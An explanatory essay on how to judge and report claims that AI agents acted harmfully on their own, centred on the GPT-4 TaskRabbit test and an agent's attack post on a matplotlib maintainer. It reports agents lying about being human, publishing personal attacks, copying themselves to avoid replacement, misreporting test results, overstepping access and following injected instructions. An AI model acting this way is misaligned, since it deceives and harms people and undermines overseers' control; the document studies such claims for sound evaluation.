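# What accounts of harmful AI agent behaviour should disclose, and how to judge them

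## What an AI agent consists of and what the claim asserts

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it can work on a task over many steps. People use agents to write programs, answer customers and work through documents. Agents sometimes do harm by deleting data, threatening someone, lying about their work or getting into a system they aren't authorised to use. Laboratories, research institutes, journalists and users publish accounts of such events, and often say that the agent acted on its own initiative.

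The addition is much harder to judge than the event. A threatening email reads the same whether a person ordered it, a test designer had removed every other way to finish the task, or the agent sent it without either pressure. These cases differ in what surrounded the model at the time, including its instructions, its tools, the code that ran it and the people who could step in.

### The parts of an agent

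An AI agent is built around a model, a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns input text into output text. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one call to the next and cannot open a file. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, therefore defines an agent as the model's parameters, θ, together with a scaffold, Σ, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent's behaviour depends on both, so two accounts can name the same model and describe agents with very little in common. A headline of the form "model X did Y" identifies the model but not the scaffold.

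*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the word scaffolding more narrowly, for the code that structures the model's inputs and outputs and passes its commands to the tools. This code also controls when the model continues or stops. The narrower sense is more useful for judging an account because it separates the code from the text that people write. That text includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. It also includes the task prompt, which states what the agent is to do in this run. A run is one complete attempt at a task. The model also receives memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions, and the earlier turns of the current conversation.

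Tools let the agent run commands, browse, send mail or spend money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access, the channels through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, its authorisation to take particular actions. An agent may have a password it has been told not to use, so an account has to cover both access and permissions. A safeguard is a filter, an approval step or a monitor that would block or flag some actions in ordinary use. The people involved include whoever writes the prompts and starts the run, and anyone who can steer or stop it.

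### One harmless run

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives six likely steps for this request: the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, looks for the source files involved, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again.

The scaffolding puts other text in front of those four words before the model receives them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order for Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. The prompt starts with a system message, the tool definitions and the standing instructions for that model. A note then says which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask first. This is followed by any instructions from the developer's configuration file, further instructions that the software gathers from several places, the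 name of the current folder and, finally, the request. Claude Code also loads a file of project rules and the opening portion of the notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions. The company, the developer, a colleague who wrote the project rules and the agent itself may therefore all have written parts of the prompt.

The model first outputs a request to run the test command. It cannot run anything itself, so the scaffolding runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. Given the errors in that result, the model outputs a request for a file search, and the scaffolding repeats these steps.

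Permissions and safeguards determine whether the model's request to edit a file is carried out. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer approves each file edit and shell command. In auto mode, a second program called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. The repaired code looks the same whether or not a person read the change. A safeguard also may not cover every tool. The sandbox in Codex, a restricted area for running commands, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

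While the agent works, the developer can stop it or type a correction, which the model receives once the current tool calls finish. When the tests pass, the model sends a message with no tool request, and the loop ends. Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result in a file on the developer's machine. Such a record of a run is called a transcript. It may or may not include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The Codex data that Bolin prints contain a readable summary of the reasoning next to an encrypted block.

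Even this routine run could look like initiative to someone who saw only part of it, because nobody told the agent which file to edit. People want agents because they can take such steps without being asked. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the similar example of a coding agent that downloads a software library because the task needs one. Anthropic also warns that Claude may follow a rule the developer never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a saved change, because the scaffolding added the rule to the conversation. The scaffolding can also remove rules. When space runs out in a long session, it replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed early instructions. An agent that breaks a rule in the fourth hour may therefore no longer have the rule in its input.

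### Five assertions in one sentence

The claim "the agent acted autonomously on a harmful goal" contains at least four assertions, and often a fifth, and each needs its own evidence.

The first part of the claim is that an act occurred. The agent sent the email or deleted the records, rather than drafting a message that was never sent or working in a simulation where the company and its staff were text files. A simulated act can still be informative, but about something other than harm that reached someone.

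The sentence also asserts that nobody asked for the act. As the test-fixing run shows, the task prompt alone cannot establish this, because a request can also come from the system prompt, a memory file, a web page the agent reads or a message someone types during the run.

By using the word "goal", the claim asserts that the end itself was harmful. Often the end was harmless, such as a faster website, and the harm came from how the agent pursued it. It also matters whose intentions the agent went against. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society. An agent that carries out a burglar's orders, for example, does what its user wants but presumably not what its developer wants.

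"Acted on" also suggests that the agent knew what it was doing. Suppose the coding agent reports that all tests pass when two of them fail. Summerfield and colleagues hold that deception requires more than a false statement that misleads someone, because the deceiver must also have an accurate representation of the facts and keep it private. A transcript can help show whether the agent knew the facts. If the scaffolding never returned the full error output, the agent was merely mistaken. If the failures appear in its input directly above the false report, ignorance is a less plausible explanation, though the agent may still have overlooked them. Ezell and colleagues sort such breakdowns into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and only some failures of decision-making resemble what people mean by intent. They say these labels describe visible flaws in behaviour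 and do not imply a human-like mind.

Some accounts assert, finally, that the agent hid what it did. Here the word scheming usually appears. It means that an agent covertly pursues goals which its developers or users did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues break the idea into component claims:

- the system has goals that diverge from those of people;
- it pursues them without instruction, or against instruction;
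- it knows that they diverge, and so uses subterfuge;
- it knows that it is an AI system which people prompt and train, and may try to influence that process.

Concealment alone is therefore weak evidence of scheming. A sales agent whose system prompt forbids any mention of a product recall will conceal the recall from customers because it is following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that scheming can be part of following instructions, and reply that such behaviour is considerably less worrying and should not be called scheming. The distinction matters for the remedy, even if it may not matter to a customer who bought the faulty product. A company can rewrite a bad system prompt in an afternoon, but a goal that training has put into a model is much harder to fix.

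### Who supplied the goal, and who supplied the means

Public accounts are much less confusing when they separate the source of the goal (who or what supplied the end the agent pursued) from the source of the means (who or what supplied the harmful method). There are four cases, each shown here with an invented example.

- A person gives the agent a harmful goal. A user tells an agent to get into a former partner's email account, and it guesses the password.
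- A person gives it a harmless goal, and the set-up suggests harmful means. An agent must publish a newsletter by noon, the editor who has to approve it is away, and the only other file in the folder contains the editor's password, so the agent logs in as the editor.
- A person gives it a harmless goal, and the agent finds harmful means itself. An agent with the job of speeding up a website deletes old customer records, though nothing in its inputs mentioned deletion.
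- Nobody gives it the harmful goal. An agent that is sorting invoices begins to copy the customer list to an outside server, which does nothing for the invoices and which no text in its inputs requests.

Only the invoice agent fits the full sentence "acted autonomously on a harmful goal". An honest account of the website agent would say only that it chose its method autonomously, which is serious in itself. How to judge the newsletter case depends largely on how hard the set-up pushed the agent. The agent could behave the same way whether a test designer deliberately planted the password and removed every honest route, or a careless office left the password where the agent could find it.

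The invoice example is also the easiest to misjudge. If one of the invoices contained a hidden line telling the agent to send out the customer list, then an attacker supplied the goal. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user, who never saw the line, would sincerely report that the agent had acted against its employer.

A goal that "nobody gave" an agent can still come from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one the researchers intended.

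Many published experiments on scheming do not show a model pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Summerfield and colleagues observe that researchers often give the model its goal, or hint at it, and then set up a way to achieve it that most people would call unethical. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They found broader evidence for strategic deception than for any of the other seven properties they examined, but still rated it no higher than "weakly plausible", partly because they could not tell goal-directed deception from pattern matching under artificial prompts. That rating is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. It is also of little use for judging the much stronger agents of late 2026, but the same reason for doubt applies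 to any newer experiment with the same design.

### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when someone leads it to, while its propensity is what it tends to do without being led. Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with shutdown. A system may try to stop researchers from switching it off but not know which commands would work, or it may be able to prevent shutdown when told to but show no tendency to do so otherwise.

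Capability and propensity claims need different evidence. One success under direct orders is enough to prove a capability. To establish a propensity, an account needs to report a rate, with the number of runs, the number in which the behaviour occurred and the instructions the agent had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensities as how often and why systems use capabilities that undermine control, and a percentage alone doesn't explain why.

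Test scores tend to mix ability with tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion. A low score might therefore hide considerable ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes using system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3, and scoring its answers against a lower and an upper bound for each test item. If system prompts can shift a model's tendencies this way, a measured tendency describes the model under a particular prompt, and the claim "this model tends to blackmail people" is incomplete without that prompt.

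An agent's opportunity to cause harm is also separate from its inclination to do so. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, as reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, lists propensities such as "lawlessness" separately from affordances such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. An agent can do more damage if it has a bank account and no supervisor, even if its inclinations stay the same.

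Summerfield and colleagues grant that capability alone creates a risk, but of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring only if those people mean well. However, a demonstration in which a model follows orders has very little value as evidence about autonomy.

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the kinds of cause it can reveal. In their scheme, a user's prompts provide evidence only about the agent's circumstances, while the agent's reasoning text and actions also provide evidence about its design and errors. The assertions in the claim can be matched to records in a similar way.

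| Part of the claim | Disclosure that would support it |
|---|---|
| An act occurred | Tool calls and their results, with a statement of whether the systems and people were real or simulated |
| Nobody asked for it | The system prompt, the task prompt, memory, the documents the agent read and every message that people sent during the run |
| The end itself was harmful | The goal in its original wording, and runs in which the agent could reach that goal without harm |
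| The agent knew what it was doing | The passage in its input that contained the rule or the fact, and its reasoning, raw or with a note that someone summarised it |
| It hid the act | What the agent told people, next to the log of what it did, and any instruction to keep something secret |

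## How missing details mislead readers

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known story of an AI agent deceiving someone comes from the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. OpenAI had let a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), test whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. The company illustrated the tests with five short bullet points. In them, the model asks a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asks, half joking, whether the customer is a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud", writes that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It then claims to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplies the answer.

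The bullet points leave out ARC's instructions and everything that ARC's staff did during the run. Journalists had to guess at both, and their guesses conflicted. Vice reported that GPT-4 had deceived a person to achieve its goal, though it noted that the details were unclear. Futurism mistook the model's reasoning for an instruction and reported that someone had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot.

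The frightening version of the story lasted longer. In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that GPT-4 had failed a CAPTCHA test, gone to TaskRabbit by itself and duped the worker. He took this as proof that AI can already manipulate people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reprints the passage. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", a heading chosen by a program, according to the database's English entry.

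The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later released a partial transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, because the story had attracted more attention than it expected. In the prompt, ARC gave the model the overall objective of autonomous replication and adaptation. ARC also told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use 2Captcha (a service that solves them for a fee), and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. ARC supplied a TaskRabbit login, an email address, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher followed the model's instructions for typing and clicking, and described the resulting screen to it in text.

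The worker opened the account without asking about robots. When the model tried to log in, another CAPTCHA appeared, and the model wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this step, writing instead that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs but its worker could. The model went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle. The worker asked the question about the robot after the website showed a second one. According to the transcript, the model wrote both the excuse and the reasoning before it. The worker solved the second puzzle, but it had timed out by the time the model returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the run.

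ARC explains that it allowed such help to explore capabilities that models of the time did not quite have. This is appropriate when testing what a model can do, but not when testing what it tends to do. ARC stopped helping stuck agents in its later tests.

The transcript supports part of the claim. A real person was told a lie by a customer that did not exist. The model's prompt included the reason it could not solve CAPTCHAs, and the reasoning line makes an innocent mistake unlikely.

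It is a little less certain whether anyone asked the model to lie. The published text contains no such request, and the sentence the researcher inserted only directed the model back to the worker. But ARC withheld the exact wording of the opening prompt, and a fake name is at least a hint that the customer should pass for a person.

The rest of the claim is wrong because ARC supplied both the goal and the plan of hiring someone, so Harari credits the agent with inventing a step that was in its instructions. The model did come up with the lie itself. But although it hid the truth from the worker, it wrote its reasoning where the researcher could read it, which is very different from scheming against its developers.

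Quanta Magazine discounts even the lie, arguing that a chatbot produces statistically likely text and that poor eyesight is a likely reason for a woman named Mary Brown to need help. This may well explain why the model chose that excuse. But it was still a lie, because the line before it is about hiding that the writer is a robot, which a human Mary Brown would have no need to do. The likelihood of the excuse also makes no difference to a worker who is misled by it.

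The blog post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* makes a more procedural complaint. The visible task was to obtain an account and its login details, and the worker had delivered both before any question about robots came up. The blogger thinks a fair researcher would have stopped there and tried another run. That charge of unfairness is too strong, because checking that a login works seems a natural part of the job. But the post does identify an omission from the five bullet points. The lie came up in a part of the run that happened only because a person had put the agent back on course.

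### Clever Hans, Washoe and Nim

Specialists with full access to their subjects have made the same kind of mistake. Summerfield and colleagues describe Clever Hans, a horse that astonished crowds in the early twentieth century by stamping out the answers to sums. The trainer was unknowingly cueing the horse when to respond, so a spectator who watched only the horse would have thought it was doing arithmetic.

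Ape-language research repeated the error on a larger scale. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned to use 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which became famous as a compound she had invented. But she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were in front of her, and we can't tell which explanation is right from an anecdote. Francine Patterson credited the gorilla Koko with more than 1,000 signs, and in 1978 she declared that language was no longer exclusive to humans.

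Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Unlike his colleagues, he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and counted the signs so that he could analyse them statistically. When he studied the videos, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs that suited the situation. He also considered a more mundane explanation that others had not tested, that the animals signed almost at random until they were given food or tickled. Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs is a string of repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

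Summerfield and colleagues use this history to warn researchers who study scheming, whom they accuse of relying too much on anecdote. It also helps show what an account should include. Terrace could find the cues because his recordings showed the trainers as well as the chimpanzee. OpenAI's five bullet points mention GPT-4 and the worker but leave out the researcher. Unlike the trainers, ARC's staff knew that they were intervening, and they marked the inserted sentence in the transcript. But readers of the shorter version could not tell that anyone had given a deliberate hint.

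### Why readers supply an intention

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames language for part of the effect. She told Quanta Magazine that nobody worries that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will try to avoid a shutdown to finish a video, because Sora does not talk to its users. A system that writes "I should make up an excuse" sounds as if it has a motive.

People also read too much motive into each other's behaviour. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes as giving too little weight to a person's situation and too much to their disposition. A closely related term, correspondence bias, means inferring that someone's behaviour reflects their character or beliefs even when the situation would explain it.

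The classic demonstration is Edward Jones and Victor Harris's *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967). In their first experiment, American students read a short essay that either defended or attacked Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some were told that the writer had been free to choose a side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. All the students then estimated what the writer really thought, on a scale from 10 (firmly against Castro) to 70 (firmly for him).

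When the writer had a choice, the students put the writer of the favourable essay at about 60 and the writer of the hostile one at about 17. When the side was assigned, the ratings were about 44 and 23. The gap shrank from roughly 42 points to 21, so the students did take the assignment into account, but half of the gap remained even though they knew the writer had not chosen the position.

Some of that remaining gap may not be an error. People may argue better for a side they like, so an assigned essay can be weak evidence of its author's views. Harmful behaviour under instruction can likewise be weak evidence about a model, because the model might have refused. The students' mistake, if they made one, was to infer far more from the essay than an assigned position could support.

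Jones and Harris's students learned about the assignment as part of the task, but many readers of a news story about an AI agent never get as far as the agent's instructions. They may miss other caveats too. Twelve pages before the TaskRabbit example, OpenAI warned that the examples in the card were "cherry picked", and just after it, OpenAI reported that ARC had found the tested versions ineffective at autonomous replication. Harari's version includes neither caveat. No experiment described here compared a headline with an appendix directly, but if a plain statement removes only half of the effect, a prompt printed in an appendix is unlikely to correct the impression from a headline that the agent acted on its own, so accounts should give the instruction in the same sentence as the act.

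Even a careful correction can contain errors. Quanta Magazine wrote its article to correct the TaskRabbit story and had ARC's transcript, but four days after publication it had to correct its own description of how humans had guided the model. The corrected text still says at one point that OpenAI's researchers gave the model its account and false identity, when in fact ARC did.

Readers see intention in only some of what an AI system does. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports an experiment in which 59 people interpreted replies that did not fit the conversation. Those who believed an AI had written the replies attributed them to misunderstanding more often, and to irony less often, than those who believed a human had. The title's "partial intentional stance" means treating AI as having intentions, but less fully than a person. GPT-4's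 excuse, by contrast with these replies, fitted its situation perfectly, which may be why so few people thought of it as a malfunction.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides more direct evidence on blame. About 160 British and American participants read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. One group read that the user had ordered the hacking. Another read that the user had only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking itself. In the third version, the AI also chose the goal of making money, because it had concluded that money would increase its influence over society. Participants then rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

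| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame on AI | Blame on user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Adding one line about who ordered the hacking changed how much people blamed the AI by more than 25 points. This is more encouraging than the essay experiment, because it suggests that people adjust their judgement substantially when they learn from the story itself who gave the order. If an account omits such an order, its readers would presumably assign blame close to the figure in the second row, even though the facts match the first row.

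The bottom two rows are almost identical, and their causal ratings did not differ significantly. So participants hardly distinguished an AI that chose a bad method for someone else's harmless goal from one that developed a wish for power, although the second is far more alarming to anyone worried about loss of control. A writer with evidence about the source of the goal can't assume that readers will see why it matters.

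Carro and Lagnado also found that participants judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that performed the same action. When the story included the developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause and reduced the user's share, but not the AI's. The crime was invented, and the text spelled out every contribution, which real accounts rarely do. The ratings also describe how people assign responsibility, which may differ from how they should.

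### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much one missing detail matters. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a general tendency to sabotage its users. Someone then publishes one transcript in which it does so. The reader doesn't know the prompt, and estimates that a run would show sabotage 50% of the time if the model had the tendency and 5% of the time if it did not. The transcript is therefore ten times as likely if the model has the tendency as it is if the model doesn't.

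Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio. A reader who starts at a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, ends at odds of 10 to 9, or a probability of 53%, after reading one transcript.

Suppose the reader then learns what the prompt said. If it urged the model to reach its goal at all costs, and the set-up left sabotage as the only route, nearly any model might take it. The reader would revise the estimated probability of sabotage to 0.9 for a model with the tendency and 0.6 for one without it. If the prompt instead expressly forbade sabotage, even a model with the tendency would often hold back, but one without it would almost never go ahead, so the estimates would become 0.3 and 0.01.

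| What the reader knows | Chance of the transcript with the tendency | Chance without it | Ratio | Probability of the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript only | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |
| The prompt urged the goal at all costs and left one route | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| The prompt forbade the act | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 77% |

The new ratios replace the old ratio of 10, which was estimated without knowing the prompt. Multiplying the old ratio by a new one would count the same transcript twice.

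Disclosure can therefore strengthen a claim as well as weaken it. If a laboratory's agent broke an explicit prohibition, a report that leaves out the prohibition omits the laboratory's best evidence. In the version with the pressing prompt, the transcript still raises the probability a little, from 10% to 14%, much as a reader might learn a little about an author from an assigned essay.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely sabotage is from a model with the tendency than from one without it, not on how often sabotage occurs. Even a model with the tendency sabotages three times as often under the pressing prompt as under the prohibition (0.9 against 0.3), yet each case under the pressing prompt is much weaker evidence of the tendency. An account that highlights the 90% rate and omits the pressure leads readers to mistake the weaker evidence for the stronger.

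People also start from different priors. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve what people ask of it. Mitchell replied that this is a doubtful assumption about intelligence, since a person sent to fetch coffee does not begin by accumulating all the world's resources. Neither gave a number, but if a reader persuaded by Hinton started at 50%, the three results in the table would be 91%, 60% and 97%. A reader who sided with Mitchell and started at 1% would get 9%, 1.5% and 23%. The two readers would still disagree after seeing the prompt, but it would move both their estimates in the same direction.

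Hinton's own retelling shows how hard it can be to find the prompt used in a test. In a July 2025 lecture, he described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers would replace it. He concluded that the chatbot did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine compared his story with transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming. In those transcripts, a person had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. That would put the case close to the second row of the table. But Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, so the magazine's transcripts may come from a different test than the one he described.

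A reader who cannot see the prompt should also ask how common pressing prompts are. The estimate of 0.05 assumes that they are rare. If a model without the tendency commits sabotage in 60% of runs under pressure, its overall rate reaches 5% when only one prompt in twelve is pressing. If instead half of all tests use the pressing prompt and half use the prohibition, the harmful transcript is only about twice as likely with the tendency as without it. The reader should then raise their estimate that the model has the tendency from 10% to 18%, not 53%. About 94% of the harmful transcripts from such a mixture would come from the pressing prompt.

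Publishing only selected transcripts weakens the evidence further. Suppose, using the original estimates, that a tester ran the model 50 times and published only the worst transcript. Even a model without the tendency, with a 5% chance of sabotage in each independent run, would have a 92% chance of sabotaging at least one of the 50 runs. A reader who learns how the transcript was chosen should therefore lower their estimate of the probability that the model has the tendency to about 11%, almost where it started. The number of harmful runs would be much stronger evidence, because a model with the tendency would produce about 25 in 50 attempts, and one without it two or three.

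## Reporting what people told the agent

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. The public knew almost nothing about the agent's instructions for six days, until its operator came forward anonymously and released some of them. The AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh's account of the affair, includes the operator's statement and the agent's full personality file.

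The model received those instructions in several pieces, from more than one author. Most agents receive instructions this way, so a sentence like "we gave it a simple prompt" discloses little.

### The instructions in order

The system prompt comes first, and the company that deploys the agent can change it overnight. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in May 2025 brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt that directed a specific response on a political topic. Anyone who tested Grok before the change would have been testing different instructions under the same product name. An account should therefore give the exact text in force when the behaviour occurred, its author and the date of the last change. A paraphrase tends to keep the role ("a customer service assistant") and leave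 out the exceptions. If there was no system prompt, as can happen when a developer calls a model directly, the account should state that, since readers can't otherwise tell whether the prompt was absent or just not reported. Behaviour that is oddly specific for the request, as Grok's was, is one sign that an account has omitted instructions.

Accounts should also disclose the agent's personality and memory files. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent's character in a text file named SOUL.md. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) explains that the software assembles such files into the system prompt when the agent runs. The agent's owner may therefore have written part of the "system prompt", and so may the agent itself, because OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it. Readers therefore need both the version in force when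 the act took place and a history of who changed which line. MJ Rathbun's operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had been added to the file.

A paraphrase can leave out an important part of an instruction. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the same file has instructions not to be an asshole and not to leak private material, followed by "Everything else is fair game." A writer could truthfully report either that the operator had told the agent to behave decently or that the operator had allowed it almost anything.

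Outsiders can sometimes tell that an agent has a personality file without seeing it. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* examined agents' public profiles and found that 29.0% followed a recognisable persona format, with trait lists or lines like "I am a such-and-such who". An agent with a distinctive personality and favourite causes probably has such a file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) shows how to disclose one, by printing its agents' configuration text. One agent, labelled Maverick, has rules that include "Act on your own judgment. Do not wait for human input." A report that Maverick had acted without waiting for a human would be accurate, but the agent would have been following its instructions.

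Accounts mention the task prompt more often than anything else people told the agent, but they usually paraphrase it. MJ Rathbun's operator summarised the job as finding bugs in scientific software, fixing them and submitting the fixes. That is a fair summary of the goal, but the operator had also told the agent to set up a website and blog frequently about its work. A reader who knew only about the bugs would think the agent had decided to publish on its own. Ezell and colleagues point out that the wording also determines how much an agent has to interpret, since "a concise summary" leaves more room than "a three-sentence summary". An account that begins with the agent's first action, or only paraphrases the agent's purpose, has probably left out the task prompt.

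Earlier messages can change the meaning of later ones. Someone may spend the first ten messages persuading a model that it is taking part in an authorised exercise, and the eleventh will then look like a routine request. The account should publish the conversation from its first message, or state how many messages it cuts and where. Paraphrase tends to lose the order of events, so readers cannot tell whether the agent learned a fact before or after it acted. If an agent refers to an agreement that is not in the published text, something is missing from the account.

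Documents need a separate entry because they can carry prompt injections. Ezell and colleagues mention one against Microsoft 365 Copilot that arrived in an email. For each document that mattered, an account should give the text, who put it there and when, and whether the agent had to open it to do its job. A suspiciously convenient discovery, such as the password in the newsletter example, is a reason to ask whether someone planted it. Agents also read material that nobody arranged for them to find. MJ Rathbun's operator said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and whatever it read there was also part of its inputs.

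The last things to report are the messages and approvals sent during the run, which people leave out because they are short and seem trivial. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator "usually" answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". That reply contains nothing harmful, but it handed back a decision that the agent had brought to a person. After the attack on Shambaugh drew criticism, the operator told the agent "you should act more professional". If a report doesn't say when that message was sent, a reader could mistake it for an earlier rule that the agent had broken.

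People often approve an agent's action with a click and no text, so the record should show what the approver could see when they clicked and how often they refused. A missing message often leaves an unexplained change of direction in the transcript. In the TaskRabbit case, the missing message was a sentence the researcher had inserted.

### Ordering, urging, hinting, silence and forbidding

Besides quoting the instructions, an account should say how far they called for the behaviour, because "the agent was told to" can refer to very different degrees of instruction. The table shows these degrees using the invented agent from earlier, which speeds up a website by deleting old customer records.

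| Degree | What the person wrote | What the deletion is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | "Delete the old customer records." | The agent can do it and will comply |
| Urging | "Get the site under one second, whatever it takes." | The agent chose a harmful method under pressure |
| Hinting | "The customer table is what slows everything down." | The agent took up a suggestion |
| Silence | "Make the site faster." | The agent chose the method itself, perhaps without seeing the harm |
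| Forbidding | "Make the site faster. Do not delete customer data." | The agent broke a rule, or lost track of it |

Silence is the hardest of these to report, because a writer can only show it by publishing everything.

Real instructions often mix encouragement and restraint. MJ Rathbun's file includes "Don't stand down" and instructions to push back when necessary and call things out, but also a request for "charm over cruelty". A fair account quotes both the sentence that most encouraged the act and the one that most discouraged it. Prohibitions also differ in strength. "Don't be an asshole" leaves the agent to judge what counts, and an agent that believed it was exposing an injustice might not think the rule applied. Breaking that rule is therefore much weaker evidence of defiance than breaking "never write about a maintainer by name" would have been.

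An account should report delegation, such as "respond how you want", as an instruction. Delegation doesn't fit neatly into the table because the person names no method, as with silence, but also tells the agent that nobody will check.

### The matplotlib post, before and after

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, linked to Shambaugh's first post on 12 February and described the agent as "autonomous enough" to answer the rejection with a link to its own blog post (Willison, 2026). In a follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that either a person had prompted the attack, directly or through the personality file, or the behaviour had emerged from a harmless file that the agent had edited itself.

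Shambaugh then looked for evidence in the agent's public activity. It had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The pattern is good evidence that software was producing the activity, but one message from the operator in the seventh hour would leave the same pattern, and Shambaugh himself wrote that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the post. Gizmodo noticed that an earlier entry on the agent's blog, titled "Today's Topic", looked like a template, which suggested that the agent was not acting autonomously. A reader named Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's blog entry about the affair, *Malicious AI* (2026), wrote that nobody could know the agent was autonomous "unless we see the prompt".

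Feenberg was right at the time, because the public evidence was consistent with all four combinations of goal and means, from a person ordering the attack to an agent acting on a grudge that nobody gave it.

The operator's statement, if true, narrows the possibilities considerably. On this account, a person gave the agent a harmless goal and the idea of keeping a blog, but nobody ordered an attack, and the operator did not read the post before it went up. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, which gave the agent a ready-made way to describe a rejection. The case therefore falls between the newsletter agent, whose set-up suggested the harmful method, and the website agent, which found one itself. It is somewhat closer to the website agent, because the released text doesn't mention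 maintainers, retaliation or looking into anyone's history.

Releasing the file also strengthened the claim in one respect. Before that, a reader could suppose that the operator had used an elaborate trick to get round the model's training. Shambaugh found no sign of one in the file, which is crude but fairly ordinary. If text this mild was enough, other people's agents could behave the same way without anyone intending it.

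Shambaugh now estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent at all. Within the 75%, he distinguishes between the operator writing a combative file and the agent making the file combative through its own edits. The misspelt lines ("Your a scientific programming God!") look human, while others read like a model's prose. A dated history of the file would largely settle which of the two happened. Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward, but the release did not include it.

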